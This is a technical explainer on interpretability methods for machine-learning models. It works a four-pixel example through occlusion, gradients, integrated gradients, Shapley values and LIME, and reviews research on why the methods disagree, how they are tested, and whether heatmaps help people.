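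LIME and COAR each describe one trained model, whereas a datamodel describes what a training procedure tends to produce from different subsets of the data. Two networks trained by the same procedure can behave differently. If a hospital used a datamodel to find out why its network had flagged a patient, the answer would be about networks trained that way and might not hold for the one it had installed.

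A technique that works on one object does not automatically work well on another. In all three of Shah and colleagues' image experiments, COAR predicted the effects of switching off filters or other components better than two methods that apply integrated gradients to components. Ghorbani and Zou object to treating the neurons of one layer as input features, because the resulting scores ignore interactions with neurons in other layers. Shah and colleagues also point out that setting a component's weights to zero pushes later activations into an unusual range rather than removing the component from the network.

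Zhang and colleagues discuss the view that the three areas have benefited from developing separately and should continue to do so. Each area has its own useful comparisons. For example, data attribution can be compared with other ways of selecting training data, and component attribution with other ways of pruning a network. These comparisons are a good reason to keep separate benchmarks, but they don't count against the shared techniques. Some empty cells in Zhang and colleagues' table may stay empty. Feature attribution can learn a mask that hides unimportant pixels, but a mask over training data would need an entry for every example, and the analyst would have to learn it together with the model, which they consider infeasible.

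### Importance as a form of answer

Pixels, training points and filters can all have importance scores, so importance describes the form of an answer, which is one number for each item. Ghorbani and Zou divided uses of the Shapley value into feature, sample and element importance as early as 2020. "Importance-based" can therefore name one of the three kinds of explanation only if it means the importance of input features. Otherwise Data Shapley and COAR would belong there too, and readers could no longer tell from the category what an explanation points to.

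"Attribution" has a similar problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reserves the word for dividing a single prediction among input features, which would exclude what Zhang and colleagues call data attribution.

The four-pixel model illustrates the difference between importance-based and representation-based scores. For the left line, the pixel x1 has an importance of 1, since switching it off lowers the output from 1 to 0. Setting the hidden unit h1 to 0 also lowers the output to 0, while setting h2 to 0 doesn't change it, so h1 gets a score of 1 and h2 a score of 0. All three scores are numbers obtained by removal, but the score for x1 is importance-based, while those for h1 and h2 are representation-based because they describe units inside the model. The weights were set by hand, so there are no training points to score.

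A reader can't tell from a component's score what the component responds to. The score of 1 for h1 shows that the output depends on h1, but the reader needs the formula or a series of test images to learn that h1 detects a line on the left. Ghorbani and Zou had the same problem, so they generated pictures of what their highest-scoring filters responded to. Component attribution is therefore only part of the representation-based methods, which also include probes that describe what activations encode without scoring effects on the output.

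### Eight methods placed

Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how the loss on one example would change if a training example counted for slightly more or less. A sparse-autoencoder attribution graph links active features by how much each contributed to the next and to the output. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar method, sparse feature circuits, which uses gradients to find the features relevant to a behaviour and the connections between them.

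| Method | Kind and reason | What varies, and technique | One prediction or many | Access | Vocabulary and its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Importance-based: scores parts of the input | Input; removal, then a fitted linear model | One | Outputs | Words or image patches; the analyst chooses the division |
| Integrated gradients | Importance-based: scores input features | Input; gradients along a path | One | Gradients | Pixels or tokens; the input format |
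| TCAV | Representation-based: tests a direction in the activations | Activations; gradient | Many, usually one class | Activations and gradients | A named concept; the analyst |
| Sparse-autoencoder attribution graph | Representation-based: links features learned from activations | Activations; usually gradients | One, or one behaviour | Activations and gradients | Learned features; somebody names them afterwards |
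| Influence functions | Example-based: score training examples | Weight of a training example; gradients | One | Gradients and training set | Training examples; the dataset |
| Prototype network | Example-based: shows cases the input resembles | Nothing; the comparison is part of the model | One, with prototypes shared by all | Control over the model's design and training | Parts of images; training selects them |
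| Counterfactual example | Example-based: shows an altered input | Input; search for a different output | One | Outputs, sometimes gradients | A complete input; the search produces it |
| Language model's own written explanation | None of the three: can refer to anything | Nothing; text generation | Usually one | Written output | Ordinary words; the model |

### Placements that depend on a definition

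LIME's place depends on whether the reader uses its feature scores or the linear model it fits. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) classifies methods by technical objective and separates feature attribution from approximation by a surrogate. It also notes that people often adapt a method from one objective to another and overlook the differences. The choice affects how to check LIME's result. To check the scores, the reader tests whether changing the high-scoring features changes the output, and to check the linear model, how well it predicts the original model's outputs for similar inputs.

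A counterfactual X-ray is an example-based explanation if the software shows the whole image, but an importance-based one if it shows only the changed pixels, even though it may not give each pixel a score. TCAV is also importance-based for anyone who counts a concept as a feature. The table lists TCAV as representation-based because its concept is a direction in activation space, not a part of the input.

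Whether the attribution graph counts as component attribution depends on the definition of "component". Zhang and colleagues exclude sparse autoencoders from component attribution in the strict sense, because these autoencoders learn new components instead of scoring those the network already has. They accept that an analyst can then score the learned features, which is what the graph does. On either definition, the graph is representation-based, since its features are computed from activations.

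A prototype network also uses activations, because it compares image regions after processing them. It is example-based because the reader sees parts of images. Its explanation is built in, but that does not make it a fourth kind of method. Chen and colleagues argue that models designed to be readable serve the same objectives as post hoc methods, and that their designers should say which objective their models serve.

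Sorting methods by the user's question gives another set of groups. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) separates questions about the data, the model and its decisions. It puts LIME under the model, because LIME describes how inputs affect outputs, and puts TCAV and counterfactuals under decisions. LIME could just as well go under decisions, since it usually explains a single output. The "data" class is easy to confuse with example-based explanation, but it contains methods such as clustering, which describe the structure of a dataset and can be run without a model.

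### Explanations that a language model writes itself

A language model will write a reason for its answer if a user asks for one, and some models also write out reasoning before they answer. Both are natural language explanations, which Dembinsky and colleagues treat as a separate type. The tutorial outline *Explain AI Models*, by Zhang, likewise lists "self-explanatory" and reasoning language models separately from feature, data and component attribution.

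A model's written explanation of its own output fits none of the three kinds because it has no fixed subject. If a model rejects a loan application and writes that the applicant's income was too low, the explanation is about an input feature, but it could just as well have been about earlier applications or the model's own calculation. In each case, the model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, without anyone removing a feature, computing a gradient or fitting a simple model.

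These explanations are attractive because they use familiar concepts, and an analyst doesn't have to collect examples of a concept or name a learned feature. But an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and there are few methods for checking faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues think 17 of their groups of metrics could be used on natural language explanations, but they found reports of direct use for only two.

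An analyst can still test each claim in the text with a method suited to what the claim is about. In the loan example, the analyst can raise the stated income, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model again. If the decision stays the same however high the income goes, the written reason is probably wrong, or at least incomplete. If the decision changes, the evidence that income mattered comes from this test, not from the model's written reason.

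A language model generates each token from the text so far, so any reasoning it writes before its answer is part of the input to that answer. An analyst can delete or alter a step and see whether the answer changes, which gives an importance-based explanation with the reasoning steps as features. A step that is important in this sense can still misdescribe how the model arrived at the answer.

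## Computing and checking feature-importance scores

A feature-importance method takes a model f, an input x and usually a baseline x′, and returns one score φᵢ for each feature i. For the left line in the four-pixel model, these scores are simple enough to compute by hand. Pixels x1 and x3 are lit, x2 and x4 are dark, and the model outputs 1. The calculations below use the all-dark image as the baseline, for which the model outputs 0.

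### Occlusion and gradients

Occlusion, such as covering patches of an X-ray with grey, scores each feature by how far the output falls without it:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

As before, x1 scores 1 because the output falls to 0 without it. x3 also scores 1 for the same reason. The pixels x2 and x4 score 0 because they already have their baseline values. The scores add up to 2, although the output is only 1.

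A gradient, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes by a tiny amount. Near the left line, f behaves like x1 + x3 − 1, so the gradient is 1 for both lit pixels. The sum inside h2 is −1, and tiny changes to x2 or x4 cannot lift it above zero, so their gradients are 0. Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This again gives x1 and x3 a score of 1 each, for a sum of 2. The sum exceeds the output of 1 because the constant −1 in h1 doesn't belong to any pixel, so it gets no score. FullGrad, one of the variants in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, includes such constants, which brings the total to 1.

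One backward pass through a network computes the gradients for all features, whereas occlusion needs a separate run for each one. But gradients describe only the immediate surroundings of the input, so they can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. The survey's example is f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with x = 1 and a baseline of 0. The output rises from 0 to 0.993, mostly before x reaches 0.5, and the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. Gradient times input therefore gives the only feature a score of 0.034. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many slightly noisy copies of the input. This makes heatmaps less speckled, but with little noise it still covers only a small region around the input.

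### Integrated gradients

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. The method averages the gradient over the whole way from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the left line, x1 and x3 both have brightness α along the path, so h1 = max(0, 2α − 1), which stays at zero until α = 1/2. The gradient for x1 is 0 over the first half of the path and 1 over the second half, so it averages 1/2. Since x1 rises by 1 in total, its score is 1/2, and x3 has the same score. The dark pixels don't change along the path, so they score 0.

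These scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. This equality is called completeness. In the levelled-off example, the single feature therefore gets the full 0.993. Software approximates the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 steps.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features. If the path brightened x1 fully before x3, the output would not change until x3 began to brighten, and x3 would get the full score of 1. The opposite order would give the full score to x1. A straight path treats the two pixels alike, which is one of the main arguments for using it.

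### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values deal with the problem of order by averaging over every order. Features arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in output when it arrives:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. Here d is the number of features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of the features.

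For the left line, x1 adds 1 if it comes after x3 and 0 if it comes before. It comes after x3 in half of all orders, so it scores 1/2, and by the same reasoning so does x3. The dark pixels add nothing in any order, so they score 0.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get the same score, a feature that never changes anything scores 0, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of their scores. The proof assumes v is already defined, so it does not settle what a model should output when a feature is "absent".

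Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating v for all 2ᵈ groups, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, includes methods that avoid this. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of the groups and works on any model. The later TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly, which is a large part of SHAP's appeal for tables of customer or patient data.

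### LIME

The analyst computes LIME's scores in four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts, such as words or image patches, and draw random masks z, in which a 1 keeps a part and a 0 removes it.
2. Run the model on each masked input.
3. Give each result a weight π(z), which is larger for masked inputs closer to the original.
4. Find the linear model g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ that minimises Σ π(z) × [f(x masked by z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where Ω is a penalty for complexity, and report its coefficients φᵢ as the scores.

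On the left line, only the four masks for x1 and x3 matter. The output is 1 if both pixels are present and 0 otherwise. With equal weights and no penalty, the best linear fit is −1/4 + z1/2 + z3/2. Each lit pixel scores 1/2, but the linear model predicts 3/4 for the left line instead of 1. Halving the weight for every pixel removed raises the scores to 2/3, and giving the all-dark image no weight raises them to 1. The choice of weights, which many users leave at its default, can therefore move LIME's scores from the Shapley values (1/2) to the occlusion scores (1).

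KernelSHAP fits the same kind of regression, but without the penalty and with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley formula. If the regression includes every mask, its coefficients equal the Shapley values.

### Why the lit pixels score 1 or 1/2

| Method | x1 | x3 | x2 and x4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
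| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

All of these scores are correct. The two lit pixels produce the output only together. Occlusion measures the effect of x1 while x3 is in place, then the effect of x3 while x1 is in place, so it counts their joint effect twice. Gradient times input also counts it twice, because it takes the slope for each pixel while the other is in place. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide a fixed total of 1 between the two pixels, so each gets half the joint effect.

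A score of 1 for x1 therefore predicts the effect of turning x1 off, while a score of 1/2 is x1's share of the output. Turning x1 off reduces the output to 0, so it is a mistake to read the score of 1/2 as meaning that the output would fall by half.

Shares can also hide how features combine. Suppose another model outputs 1 if at least one of two pixels is lit, and in the input both are lit. Each pixel again has a Shapley value of 1/2, as for the left line, although either pixel is now enough by itself. Occlusion distinguishes the two cases because it gives both pixels 0 in this model. But an analyst who saw only those zeros might conclude that neither pixel mattered.

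### Baseline, unit and absence

Before computing scores, an analyst has to decide what to compare the input with, what counts as one feature, and how to fill in absent features.

The baseline can change which pixels get credit. If x1 is already lit in the baseline, integrated gradients gives the left line's whole score to x3. If all four pixels are lit in the baseline, the output falls from 2 to 1, so x1 and x3 score 0, and the dark pixels x2 and x4 score −1/2 each. The model and the image haven't changed, but the explanation is now that the output is low because the right side is dark.

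With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels in an X-ray a score of exactly 0, whatever the network does with them. This is a problem for pneumothorax, because the trapped air appears dark. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the zero baseline almost always wrong for images and recommends a blurred or average image instead. Analysts can also average the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. The paper cites work by Pascal Sturmfels and colleagues in which zero and average baselines gave most features opposite signs. It does not consider this a failure if the analyst states the baseline, since each baseline makes a different comparison.

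The choice of what counts as one feature affects the scores, because the effects of occluding different parts of an input can overlap. Occluding x1 and x3 separately gives each a score of 1, but occluding the whole left column at once also gives a score of only 1. If the grey patches used to occlude an X-ray are much smaller than a chest drain, the network might still recognise the drain when any one patch is applied. Every patch would then score close to 0, even if the diagnosis depended on the drain. The same problem arises with language models, because a word can consist of several tokens.

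The third choice is how to fill in an absent feature when the data has correlated features, such as income and account balance. An interventional calculation fills it in independently of the features that are present, while a conditional calculation uses values consistent with those features.

Suppose pixels x1 and x3 are always both lit or both dark in the data, each case half the time, and a model outputs x1. Its average output is 1/2. For an image with both pixels lit, the output is 1, which is 1/2 above the average. Interventional Shapley values attribute all of this difference to x1. Conditional Shapley values attribute 1/4 to each pixel, because knowing that x3 is lit is enough to predict the output, even though the model never uses x3.

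Researchers disagree about which calculation to use. According to the survey, Dominik Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional calculation for almost all uses because using the conditional one confuses association with causation. Kjersti Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional calculation for risk management because the interventional one runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. For debugging a model, the interventional calculation seems better, since the conditional one can misleadingly give a score to a feature the model doesn't use.

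However, the impossible combinations are a real weakness. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create, so the explanations hide the discrimination. An auditor who suspects deliberate concealment therefore cannot rely on either method with its usual masks.

### Why the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two of them almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They counted results as conflicting if they had different top features, a different order among them, or opposite signs. Almost none counted different scores as a conflict, because 24 of the 25 thought that scores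 from different methods were not directly comparable.

The group turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. With k = 2, the four methods in the table above all rank x1 and x3 highest on the left line, so their feature agreement with each other is 1. Integrated gradients with the all-lit baseline has neither pixel in its top two, so its feature agreement with each of them is 0. Changing the baseline of one method can therefore affect the explanation more than switching to another method.

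Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that explanations often disagreed across every type of model and data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a median rank correlation below 0.5 in these experiments, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation. In a further study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

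Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain the conflicts by treating eight methods as versions of one procedure. Each method fits a simple linear model g to the original model f over a neighbourhood of altered inputs. The methods use different neighbourhoods, and they differ in whether g must match the outputs or the gradients of f.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
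|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus random noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Input plus random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Occlusion | One feature masked at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Random masks, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
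| KernelSHAP | Random masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |

The account fits the left line well. Close to the image, the slope for each lit pixel is 1. Across all the dimmer copies of the image, down to black, the slope is 0 for half of them and averages 1/2. Han and colleagues list Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT among the methods the account does not cover.

They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the distance between f and the nearest model of the simple kind. If f is linear, that distance is zero and the theorem no longer implies any error. For a strongly curved model, no single set of linear scores can be right everywhere, so it makes little sense to ask for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood.

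The same reasoning applies to tests of explanations, where the choice of test can largely determine which method does best. Han and colleagues used a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They altered the features that each method had scored lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

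A widely used measure called infidelity shows this on the left line. It averages, over a set of alterations, the squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. If the test removes only x1 or only x3, the error is 0 for the occlusion scores and 1/4 for the integrated-gradients scores. If the test also includes removing both pixels, with all three removals weighted equally, the occlusion error rises to 1/3 and the integrated-gradients error falls to 1/6.

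Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that would recover the original model exactly if that model were simple. For continuous data, this rule favours gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which return a linear model's weights. The unmodified versions of the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For features that can only be 0 or 1, the rule favours occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP, because small changes and half-lit pixels don't exist in such data. Integrated gradients would therefore be a questionable choice for the four-pixel model.

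*Local Additive Feature Attribution* suggests investigating a conflict between two methods by first checking that they explain the same output in the same units, then comparing their baselines and treatment of absent features, and then estimating each method's approximation error. The methods really disagree only if all of these match, and the survey attributes any other disagreement to the choices rather than the model. That is slightly too strong, because the effect of those choices can depend on the model. For a linear model and an all-zero baseline, the four methods in the left-line table would all give the same scores, so the gap between 1 and 1/2 shows that this model's pixels interact.

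Another response is to train the model so that explanation methods disagree less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives engineers a way to control the amount of disagreement during training. This could make a model easier to work with, but two methods can agree and still both be misleading.

### The randomisation test

Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a way to test heatmaps without knowing the correct one. In one version, the tester replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, either in a single layer or in successively more layers, and recomputes the heatmap. In the other, the tester compares heatmaps from a network trained on shuffled labels with those from a network trained on the correct labels. A heatmap that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network has learned.

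The four-pixel model shows why this is worth checking. A useless method that returns the image itself as the scores gives 1 to x1 and x3 and 0 to the others for the left line, the same scores as occlusion. If we change the weight of x3 in h1 from 1 to 0, the output for the left line and all its occlusion scores fall to 0, but the useless method still returns 1, 0, 1, 0.

Two methods for image networks, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed in roughly this way. Both suppress some of the signals in the backward pass, and their maps looked much the same after randomisation. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad passed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that integrated gradients and gradient times input also passed, and that the evidence for the Grad-CAM family is mixed.

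Later researchers disputed how much these results prove. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of tasks had confounded the comparison. For example, maps from a trained and an untrained network may look alike because the object in the picture is the only thing worth highlighting. Alexander Binder and colleagues objected in 2023 that strong activations in the lower layers tend to remain influential after the layers above them are randomized, so even a good map should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps can score very well, and concluded that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods.

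Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, so a black pixel scores 0 whatever the model's weights are. Part of the picture therefore stays visible in the map even after randomising the weights. How similar the maps look before and after randomisation depends partly on the picture and on the measure of similarity.

The test is still useful for catching methods that ignore the model, but passing it establishes little. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, Grad-CAM maps passed a version of the test. Yet at the hospital that supplied the training data, the better network's maps did not help distinguish correct alarms from false ones.

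### What complete scores cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proved that scores from complete and linear methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves, for example whether a slight increase in one feature would raise or lower the output. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any of a fairly rich class, which neural networks easily satisfy.

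If a model has one feature and its output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, completeness forces the feature's score to be 1. The score is the same whether the output is still rising at the input, has levelled off, or is falling from an earlier peak. If a model is a sum of such functions, one per feature, integrated gradients and SHAP score each function separately, so every feature's score has the same ambiguity.

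The theorem therefore rules out some common uses of the scores. A bank that finds a negative SHAP score for an applicant's income cannot infer from the score alone that a slightly higher income would help, because the score only compares this income with the baseline. The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed from the scores across all models in the class, so it does not show that such inferences usually fail in practice.

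An analyst can get around the theorem in several ways. If they know that the model is linear, they can safely calculate a feature's weight from its score and its distance from the baseline. They can also use gradients, occlusion or LIME with its usual weights, which are not complete and so are not covered by the theorem. Gradients directly give the effect of a very small change, though they can be badly wrong about larger ones. The most dependable way is to skip the scores, raise the applicant's income in the input and run the model again. This works whenever the analyst can state precisely what they want to know and has access to the model's outputs.

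*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about local post hoc explanations in general. A reader can deduce nothing definite about the model from a single explanation unless the developer asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs. According to the paper, it is hard to imagine that current methods would be appropriate under the EU's AI Act. That is a strong conclusion, but it suggests a modest remedy, since a developer could supply evidence of stability along with the scores.

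### Tests against a known answer

Some researchers build artificial tasks in which they can calculate the correct scores. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tested nine methods on three kinds of data, though not every method on every kind. The images were silhouettes of invented birds with removable parts, such as a beak or wings. The time series traced the outlines of the same birds. The tabular data had three features with values in steps of 0.01.

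The group defined the true importance of a bird part as how much the model's output fell when that part was removed. For the tabular data, a feature's true importance was how much the output fell when that feature was lowered by one step. The group then measured how similar each method's scores were to these values, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table data |
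|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE (averages over random masks) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

No method did well on all the data it was tested on. On the silhouettes, the differences between methods were tiny compared with the variation between images (the standard deviation for integrated gradients was 0.430). Part of the ranking was reversed on a second measure, of whether high scores fell on relevant positions. LIME scored 0.932 on it, while gradients scored 0.500, which is chance level. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute LIME's advantage to the way it divides the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background, but LIME still failed to assign the correct amount of importance to each part.

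KernelSHAP's result on the time series is weak evidence about Shapley values in general, because the analysts treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature and used a small set of reference data to keep the computation feasible. With so many features, removing one time step changes almost nothing.

The near-perfect 0.980 for gradients is also somewhat suspect, because lowering a feature by one hundredth and recording the change in output is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP measured a different quantity, since they compared the same inputs with an all-zero baseline. On the silhouettes, occluding whole bird parts would have matched the true values by construction, but the group did not include that method. The experiment shows how far methods depart from one definition of importance, but it is much weaker evidence about which method is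 best.

Karimi argues that explanations do have a ground truth, the system's causal model, which is merely hard to obtain. The four-pixel model suggests a limit to this view. Its three formulas describe the whole system but don't determine whether x1 should score 1 or 1/2, because that depends on what someone chooses the score to measure.

A less demanding test avoids the problem by checking only which features rank highest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a protocol for text classifiers by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues, who insert words that give away the answer, verify that the trained model relies on them, and check whether a method ranks those words near the top. The network that Kina and Petersen trained on deliberately skewed X-rays could be used in the same way, since they had shown that chest drains strongly affected its output. A heatmap that missed the drains would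 be wrong by almost any definition.

### What to state with the scores

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* ends with a checklist of ten items that a study should report alongside its scores. It is a proposal, not an established standard. Here it is for the integrated-gradients scores of the left line:

| Item to state | Left line |
|---|---|
| Model, input and the output explained | Four-pixel model, one image, the output f |
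| Unit of feature and any processing before display | Single pixels; signed scores, no rescaling |
| Baseline | All-dark image |
| Meaning of absence, or how the method alters inputs | A pixel takes its baseline value, independently of the others |
| Path or sampling method | Straight line from baseline to input |
| Mathematical properties that hold or fail | Complete, linear, and equal scores for interchangeable pixels |
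| Approximation error and randomness | None, because the integral has an exact solution |
| Result of a randomisation test | One altered weight (x3 in h1 set to 0) changes both scores from 1/2 to 0 |
| Measures of faithfulness and stability | Infidelity 1/6 over three removals; dimming x1 by 0.01 lowers its score by about 0.0075 |
| Known failures that could apply | The split depends on the baseline; the path contains half-lit pixels, which the data lack |

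The entry for the randomisation test is a stand-in, because a proper test would replace the weights with random numbers many times. Even with every item filled in, each score applies to a single pixel, not to a vertical line.

The last item is the easiest to neglect because it requires knowledge of the data as well as the method. The survey's example uses TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference records to explain a credit-risk model with 14 features. TreeSHAP computes these values exactly, so there is no sampling error to report. But income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and according to the illustrative report, the interventional scores understate their joint effect, which a loan officer could not tell from the two scores alone.

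## Why importance scores show where but not what

An importance score applies to one part of one input, such as pixel x1 in one image. A concept such as "vertical line" can appear in many inputs and in different places. So even when scores are correct, with a stated baseline and no approximation error, they can leave out what a person would call the reason.

### Two lines and two models

The table gives integrated-gradients scores with the all-dark baseline. The model f is the original four-pixel model. The model g outputs h1 alone, so it detects only a line on the left.

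| Model and image | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, left line | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| f, right line | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| f, average over both lines | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| g, left line | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

f outputs 1 for both lines because a column is complete, but the two maps have no pixel in common. An analyst might average them to get a global explanation. Every pixel then scores 1/4, and the columns have disappeared. A model that detects horizontal lines would have the same average over its own two lines, top and bottom, so the average doesn't even distinguish vertical from horizontal.

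For the image of the left line, f and g have the same map. Occlusion, gradients, Shapley values and LIME don't distinguish the two models on this image either. With a dark baseline, these methods use only images whose right column is dark or almost dark, and f and g give the same output on all of those images. The map therefore doesn't show whether the reason was "vertical line" or "left column".

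Running both models on the right line distinguishes them, since f outputs 1 and g outputs 0, but this test uses a second input rather than an importance map. Importance scores for the left line also distinguish them if the baseline is all-lit, because x2 and x4 then score −1/2 each for f and 0 for g. The reader would still have to recognise that the two columns are the same shape in different places.

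### What people learn from heatmaps

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe this as a problem of translating the pixel values and activations a model works with into the concepts people think in. In their example, heatmaps are made for two photographs of cats, and the ears are brighter in one heatmap than in the other. Neither map shows how important ears are for the class "cat", so somebody has to judge this by going through the pictures one by one. Yeh and colleagues add that people form concepts by grouping similar examples, and a map of a single image contains no such group.

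Kim and colleagues also tested heatmaps on people. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. To find out what a network relied on, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. Fifty online workers then looked at integrated-gradients and SmoothGrad maps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. The workers correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

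This is strong evidence against trusting heatmaps read by eye, but it is an odd test of the difference between where and what. The caption and the object are in different parts of the picture, so a reader who could add up the scores in each part might have found the answer. The workers apparently also had trouble telling where the important parts of the picture were.

A larger experiment separates the two problems better. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, gathered data from 1,150 people online and asked whether heatmaps helped them predict a model's outputs. Each participant had three training sessions. In each session, they saw five images with the model's predictions, usually with heatmaps, and then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps. One group never saw an explanation. Another saw maps of what generally catches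 the eye in a picture, which had nothing to do with the model. About 240 people in each of three tasks passed the screening:

- In the husky and wolf task, the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and half of the predictions shown were wrong.
- In the leaf task, the network distinguished two plant families that people cannot easily separate by the shape of the leaf.
- In the fox task, a standard network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the predictions shown were wrong.

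The group measured a method's utility by dividing participants' accuracy after training with heatmaps by accuracy after training without them, combined over the sessions. A value above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

| Task | Accuracy without explanations, last session | Highest accuracy with heatmaps, last session | Utility of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 84.1% (Grad-CAM) | 1.06 to 1.34 |
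| Leaves | 78.6% | 86.3% (SmoothGrad) | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 62.6% (gradient times input) | 0.90 to 1.00 |

Three methods helped significantly in the husky task and three in the leaf task, but only SmoothGrad helped significantly in both. None helped in the fox task. The maps unrelated to the model had utilities between 0.94 and 1.02, so having something extra to look at does not explain the gains.

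Colin and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure. They found a strong correlation between the maps' utility and how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, with the maps helping less when the regions were more similar. All six methods had high similarity on the foxes. Neither the methods' scores on a common faithfulness test nor the visual complexity of the maps accounted for the failure. If a map highlights snow, the viewer can see at once what the network might be using, but if it highlights a fox's ear, the network could be using a pointed tip or a broad base, since both foxes have ears.

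The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation across three tasks, and the maps failed completely in only one. The group did not add the missing information to test whether participants improved. They also cite an experiment on synthetic images in which neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped people find the features that biased a model. Thomas Fel, one of the two lead researchers, suggests a second possible cause in his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), which is that the models may reason too differently from people. He reports that training networks to imitate human explanations also made them more accurate. If he is right, part of the problem is the model, and a better explanation method would not fix that part.

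### Larger units

Single pixels mean little, so an analyst can score larger units, such as phrases in a text or superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. If the left column counts as one unit, it again scores 1 on the left line. This is easier to read than two scores of 1/2, but the analyst had to know that columns were the right unit. With rows as units, the top and bottom rows each have a Shapley value of 1/2 for the same line. f and g still have identical scores with either choice.

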